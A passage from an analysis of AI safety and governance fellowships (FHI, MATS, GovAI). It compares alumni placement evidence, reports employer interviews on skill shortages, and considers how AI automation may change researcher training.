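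The same survey is more useful on what fellows thought they had gained. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analysis's conclusion that respondents named skills less often than contacts and credentials is true only if the other answers are added together.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, about the same as MATS's own figure. Its author looked alumni up instead of relying on replies, which avoids bias from people not responding, but those who have left the field are harder to find and classify. Someone who did both a GovAI fellowship and ERA may also be counted as a success for both, so the fellowships' totals can add up to more people than entered the field.

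GovAI doesn't give a placement rate for its alumni. Its annual report for 2025 lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute among their destinations. These are impressive, but three examples don't show what share of alumni found similar jobs. The Residency will have no alumni for some time, because its first residents start in early 2027.

Ranking FHI and the later programmes by the share of people who stayed in their fields would be meaningless, even if everyone had replied. FHI's share is the highest, but it is based on only eight scholars whose plans were published, seven of whom (88%) planned to go into its fields or ones close to them. If one of the seven had chosen differently, the figure would have been 75%, the same as MATS's. FHI recorded what scholars planned to do on leaving, while MATS counted what people were doing months or years later. FHI's fields were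 also broader than AI safety. There were far fewer AI safety jobs in 2020 than there are now, so the same person might find it easier to stay in the field today.

None of the rates shows what alumni would have done without the fellowships. Founders' testimony is slightly better evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, says the company almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. He is well placed to judge, but he is also a MATS mentor, and MATS quotes him in an advertisement.

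MATS could compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, because it fills about 120 places at a time and its mentors rank the applicants. FHI was too small to run this kind of test. If 30 people in each MATS cohort fall just above the cutoff and 30 just below, four cohorts would provide about 120 people on each side, but MATS would need to follow up the people it rejected as carefully as its alumni.

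### What employers say they lack

In the last quarter of 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders on behalf of MATS. He reports impressions instead of counts. He spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research, and MATS would benefit from a finding that the field needs training programmes.

His interviewees said they most lacked people senior enough to supervise others. Each supervisor can guide only a few juniors well, so employers look for people who need little guidance. Cotton-Barratt had seen a similar shortage of mentors in 2020. Employers without time to train anyone have little use for someone like Leila, who is bright but doesn't yet know what to work on, whereas FHI paid people while they worked that out.

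Employers also told Teichman that they prefer to have worked with a candidate themselves, or to hear from a researcher they know who has. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. This favours fellowships that assign each fellow a mentor who is well known in the field.

But some of them thought three months was too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Two years at FHI would have shown the difference quite clearly. Other organisations wanted four-week trials so they could see four or five times as many candidates. Those trials would help employers choose among people who are already good, but would do little to make anyone better.

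In technical research, the hardest skill to find was research taste, which is the ability to pick promising directions, keep a project to a sensible size and decide what to do next without asking. FHI had set out to teach something very similar. Companies building the most advanced AI systems also wanted people who could navigate large, unfamiliar codebases.

Employers in governance found too few people who combined knowledge of policy with experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how a policy gets made. Interviewees thought much of this can't be learned from reading, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. They also wanted people who could explain technical matters plainly, get on with opponents and accept partial success.

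### Breadth or depth

These answers give some support to people who want to train generalists, but less than it might seem, because employers use "generalist" for two kinds of person. FHI meant a researcher, but the word can also mean a manager. MATS recently opened a track for "high-agency generalists", and MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* explains that the field has more promising ideas than general managers to carry them out. The call for GovAI's applied track, in Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships*, likewise lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the people most in demand.

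Managers need broad skills, such as recruiting staff, running a budget and getting on with scientists, but they do not need a view on humanity's distant future. Two years of reading across disciplines would be an odd way to teach those skills. FHI's programme may have helped a few people become managers, since scholars also organised summer schools and forecasting projects, but demand for managers is weak evidence that FHI was right about how to train researchers.

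Teichman's account of three types of researcher offers better evidence. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, Connectors come up with new lines of research, and Amplifiers support other people's work by managing projects or explaining results to policymakers. Technical employers currently want Iterators most, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Teichman suggests that training people who set research agendas may help the field more than training more people to follow them.

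But an organisation needs few Connectors. When a reader asked whether jobs for them would appear, Teichman replied that most organisations had begun with one Connector and a new agenda, while everyone else iterated. If a typical organisation has one Connector and 19 other researchers, a programme that trained 20 Connectors would meet the needs of 20 organisations. Most of its graduates would have to found their own organisations or take a different kind of job. MATS says that 10% of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety startup.

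Deep expertise is easier to justify for jobs in which an uninformed mistake could do serious harm. An adviser on liability for AI accidents has to know how courts treat negligence, and someone who changes the code of a widely used AI system must avoid making it worse at other tasks. Teichman found that companies mostly fill such engineering jobs with existing staff, because the work takes years of practice that no fellowship offers. Epidemiology takes longer to teach than AI risk, and the Bridge track of the MATS Residency also seeks people who already have expertise in subjects such as epidemiology, cybersecurity, diplomacy and tort law.

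Biosecurity values credentials but doesn't always require them. In one MATS stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens, such as stockpiles of masks, the mentors say that a scientific background may help but isn't required. Estimating how many masks a country needs takes less biology than studying how a pathogen escapes a vaccine. The mentors want someone who will call manufacturers, make rough calculations, build prototypes and change direction when the findings call for it.

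So the case for breadth is strongest in a field that doesn't yet have defined jobs, and it weakens once those jobs exist. AI governance had few defined jobs when FHI opened its programme in 2018. By 2026 it had government institutes, think tanks and regular fellowships, and employers could be fairly specific about what they wanted. A scholar with no specialism would probably find it harder to get a first job in the field now. GovAI's requirements combine specialism and breadth. It asks scholars for some expertise in a relevant subject and also looks for people who can judge projects by their likely impact.

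### If AI systems do the short tasks

These forecasts are conjecture, some of it by employers. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement, skill with people and the ability to direct AI systems. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years. The interviews took place in late 2025, so part of the expected change may already have happened. Forethought, a research organisation outside those companies, says in its job advertisement *Operations Associate / Manager* that it may come to need a radically larger budget for automated research.

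If the interviewees are right, FHI was right to teach researchers how to choose what to study, because that choice accounts for more of a researcher's value when an AI system can carry out a well-defined study in an afternoon. Exploration should also get faster. Leila might spend three days with an AI system on a question that would have filled a six-week project cycle, and so try ten subjects instead of three.

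But the interviewees also reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones. Experienced engineers notice badly designed code and correct it, while beginners tend to accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite all of it. The same could happen outside programming. If Leila asked an AI system how many masks a country should store, it might give her a tidy model that assumed masks last ten years. Someone who had bought masks for a hospital would notice the mistake at once, but Leila would find the answer convincing. Exploring questions this easily could leave her with ten shallow opinions and no way to tell which were wrong.

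Researchers have traditionally developed judgement by running experiments that failed and finding out why. Teichman does not say how juniors would acquire it if they no longer did this work. Trainees might therefore have to do some tasks by hand that a machine could do faster, just as schoolchildren still learn arithmetic. They might also learn one subject well enough to catch a machine's errors before they explore more widely. That would reverse FHI's order, in which scholars explored first and specialised afterwards.

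These predictions have no track record yet. When a reader asked how well the forecasts in MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up, Teichman said nobody had formally checked. His impression was that they had been right about the direction, and he suggested looking again in two years.
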